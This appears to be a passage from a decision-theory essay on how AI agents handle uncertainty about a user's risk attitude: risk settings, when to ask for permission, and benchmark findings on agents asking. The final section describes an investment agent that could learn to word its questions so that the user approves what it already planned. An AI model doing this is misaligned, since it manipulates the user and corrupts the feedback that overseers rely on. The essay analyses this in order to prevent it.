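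However, Hill's formal results don't apply here. He assumes that the decision maker is fully confident in her utilities, and one of his axioms requires her to rank all lotteries with known odds, including Safe, Middle and Risky. Cautious risk functions also violate another of his axioms, under which mixing two options with a third can make a preference indeterminate but can't reverse it.

The idea behind the theory fits best when the set represents ignorance, because the agent can then be more or less confident about the principal's attitude. If the set represents leeway, it isn't clear what the agent would be confident about. A designer could still require important decisions to satisfy a wider range of attitudes, but she would need a different argument.

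Hill also describes two options for someone who has to choose when her preferences are indeterminate. She can respect confidence, which means relying only on beliefs that are firm enough for the stakes, or go on hunches, which means using all her beliefs, however weak. His examples include a doctor who respects confidence when choosing a patient's treatment and an entrepreneur who goes on hunches by following a gut feeling.

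In Hill's account, someone with indeterminate preferences may defer if she can, and these strategies are for when she can't. An agent can't defer if it can't reach its principal. If it respects confidence and applies the worst-case rule, it considers every k from 1 to 2, values Risky at 7 and chooses Safe. If it goes on hunches, it considers only k from 1.2 to 1.4, values Risky at about 10.6 and chooses Risky. Going on hunches seems reasonable if the smaller range comes from evidence about this principal, but much less so if it is only a developer's guess.

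Respecting confidence can also produce a cycle of preferences, because the agent may use different sets of probabilities for different pairs of options. In Hill's example, someone prefers a sure 500 to a bet that wins 4,100 or loses 2,000. She prefers that bet to one that pays 1,000 or nothing, but prefers the 1,000 bet to the sure 500. The possible loss of 2,000 raises the stakes of the two comparisons that involve it, so she uses a wider set for those. Hill shows that an agent can avoid cycles by assigning stakes to each option instead of each pair.

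### Personal risk settings

If the user chooses a risk setting beforehand, the agent can defer to her without interrupting her. Thoma bases one argument for such settings on liberal neutrality, the principle that policy-makers and technology companies shouldn't impose one view where reasonable people disagree. If reasonable people disagree about risk, companies can remain neutral by letting each user set her own machine's risk attitude.

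The argument works only if the decision was the user's to make. Thoma points out that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if that choice was within her legitimate sphere of agency. A user's choice of how to invest her own savings meets this condition. But in the lane-changing example, the car's passenger is safe either way, and all the risk falls on a pedestrian and two people in another car. Those three people may also have reasonable risk attitudes, and neutrality gives no reason to prefer the passenger's attitude to theirs.

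Thoma also reports Gogoll and Müller's argument for making some of a car's ethical settings mandatory. If owners choose these settings themselves, each may pick a selfish one, even though everyone would prefer all the cars to be altruistic. A mandatory setting can then be neutral as well, because everyone has a reason to accept it. The argument doesn't help when owners disagree only about risk, since a cautious owner may gain nothing from a shared risk-neutral setting.

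A cautious setting can make an agent more dangerous to other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is very averse to being late, and whose car calculates that driving 30 mph over the speed limit gives the best chance of arriving on time. A designer therefore has to specify which bad outcomes the setting covers and limit the risks to others that any setting can permit.

### Asking after a bad outcome

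Some users will never open a settings menu but will have an opinion when a decision turns out badly. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that the agent could then tell the user that the outcome had, say, a 20% chance of happening, and ask whether she still wants it to make decisions like this one. They expect the agent to learn more about her risk attitude from her answer than from a rating of the outcome. This seems right, because a low rating may only mean that she was unlucky. It also helps that the question is about a real decision, because people asked about hypothetical decisions underestimate how cautious they would be.

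The timing of the questions could bias the answers. Someone who has just lost money may want more caution than she would want a week later. If the agent asks only after losses, these errors will all raise its estimate of k. It could avoid this by also asking after some good outcomes, in the same words. It should also tell her what she would have given up by choosing the safer option, since a 20% chance of failure is hard to judge without a comparison.

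### How well current agents judge when to ask

Recent studies of when AI agents ask mostly concern missing permission or unclear instructions, not risk attitudes. They still show whether agents notice the features of a situation that should make them stop.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten language models 156 scenarios, each with a user's instruction and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios came in pairs that were meant to differ in only one feature, such as whether the agent would move a file to the Trash or delete it permanently. Models acted less often when the action was irreversible, with drops of 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. When the stakes were higher, the drops ranged from 0 to 65 points. These figures are rough, because 13 of the 24 pairs for stakes and reversibility also differed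 in some other way.

All the models asked less often when they had to carry out a task themselves than when they judged a proposed action. One model stopped to ask in 47.5% of cases when judging, but in only 4.2% when it had to do the task with tools. A developer who tests an agent only by describing situations to it will overestimate how often it will ask.

Explicit instructions worked much better. When a written policy determined the right decision, the three models Pochampally tested scored between 97.3% and 100%. So a designer should probably specify when the agent should ask, rather than leave it to the model's judgment. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) similarly recommends that a policy tied to particular tools determine which actions are high-impact, so that the model doesn't have to infer this from the wording of a request.

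*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule for when to ask. The agent asks a human if its chance of success is below some threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. None of these conditions tests for disagreement among the permissible risk attitudes. The agent could buy a cheap, refundable ticket on a fairly reliable route without asking, even if many of those attitudes favoured a slower and safer route. The designer could add a condition that the agent calculates from the set, such as asking whenever the expected shortfall from guessing the principal's attitude is greater than the burden of asking.

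*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tests a method that makes this kind of comparison for unclear requests. The agent simulates how well it would do after an answer, subtracts a penalty for asking, and compares the result with acting at once. On one benchmark, it satisfied users' preferences 56–59% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6% better than an agent that always asked. When users could correct the agent afterwards, it often calculated that asking first had no benefit, which supports using reversible defaults where they exist.

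### When asking doesn't help

The calculations above assume that the principal knows her own attitude. Tests of AI agents often make a similar assumption. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), for example, a simulated user supplies exactly the information the researchers removed from the task. Real people may not have an answer. Cubitt and colleagues found that most of their participants were unsure of their preferences over a range of guaranteed amounts. If there is only a 50% chance that the principal can answer, the question is worth about 0.41 lives instead of 0.82.

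Her answer can also depend on the wording. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people's measured risk attitudes change depending on whether a question describes outcomes as gains or losses. If 28 people are trapped, an agent could describe Safe as saving 10 of them or as leaving 18 behind, and she might accept it under one description and reject it under the other. The agent could include both descriptions in its question.

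Asking too many questions can make the answers worthless, because people start approving requests without reading them. *Designing for Doubt* recommends that a request name the specific action and its key details, so that the user doesn't click through a vague warning. The rescue agent would therefore tell the town that the helicopter has an even chance of saving 28 people or nobody, and that the boat would save 10 for certain. If it only asked the town to approve a "high-risk action", the town would have almost no information on which to decide.

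Sometimes there is no time to ask. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its system registered an object 5.6 seconds before reaching it, but alerted the human driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. They warn that developers may be tempted to avoid legal liability by requiring users to approve an agent's plans at the last second. Nobody can give meaningful approval that quickly. An agent that handles emergencies therefore needs to learn its principal's risk attitude in advance, or use a default such as Buchak's if it hasn't learned it.

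An agent may also influence the attitude it asks about. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an investment agent that learns from its user's ratings. A cautious user might reward it for every safe investment, even though a long series of them will almost certainly earn her less. Such an agent could also learn to phrase its questions so that she approves what it already planned to do. Her answers would then seem to confirm that it had matched her attitude.

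A designer can make it harder for the agent to influence the user's answers by fixing the wording of the questions in advance and not rewarding the agent for approval. The designer can also compare the user's answers with choices the user made before having the agent. If the user now seems much bolder, she may have learned from experience, or the agent may have persuaded her. Someone other than the agent should ask her which it was.
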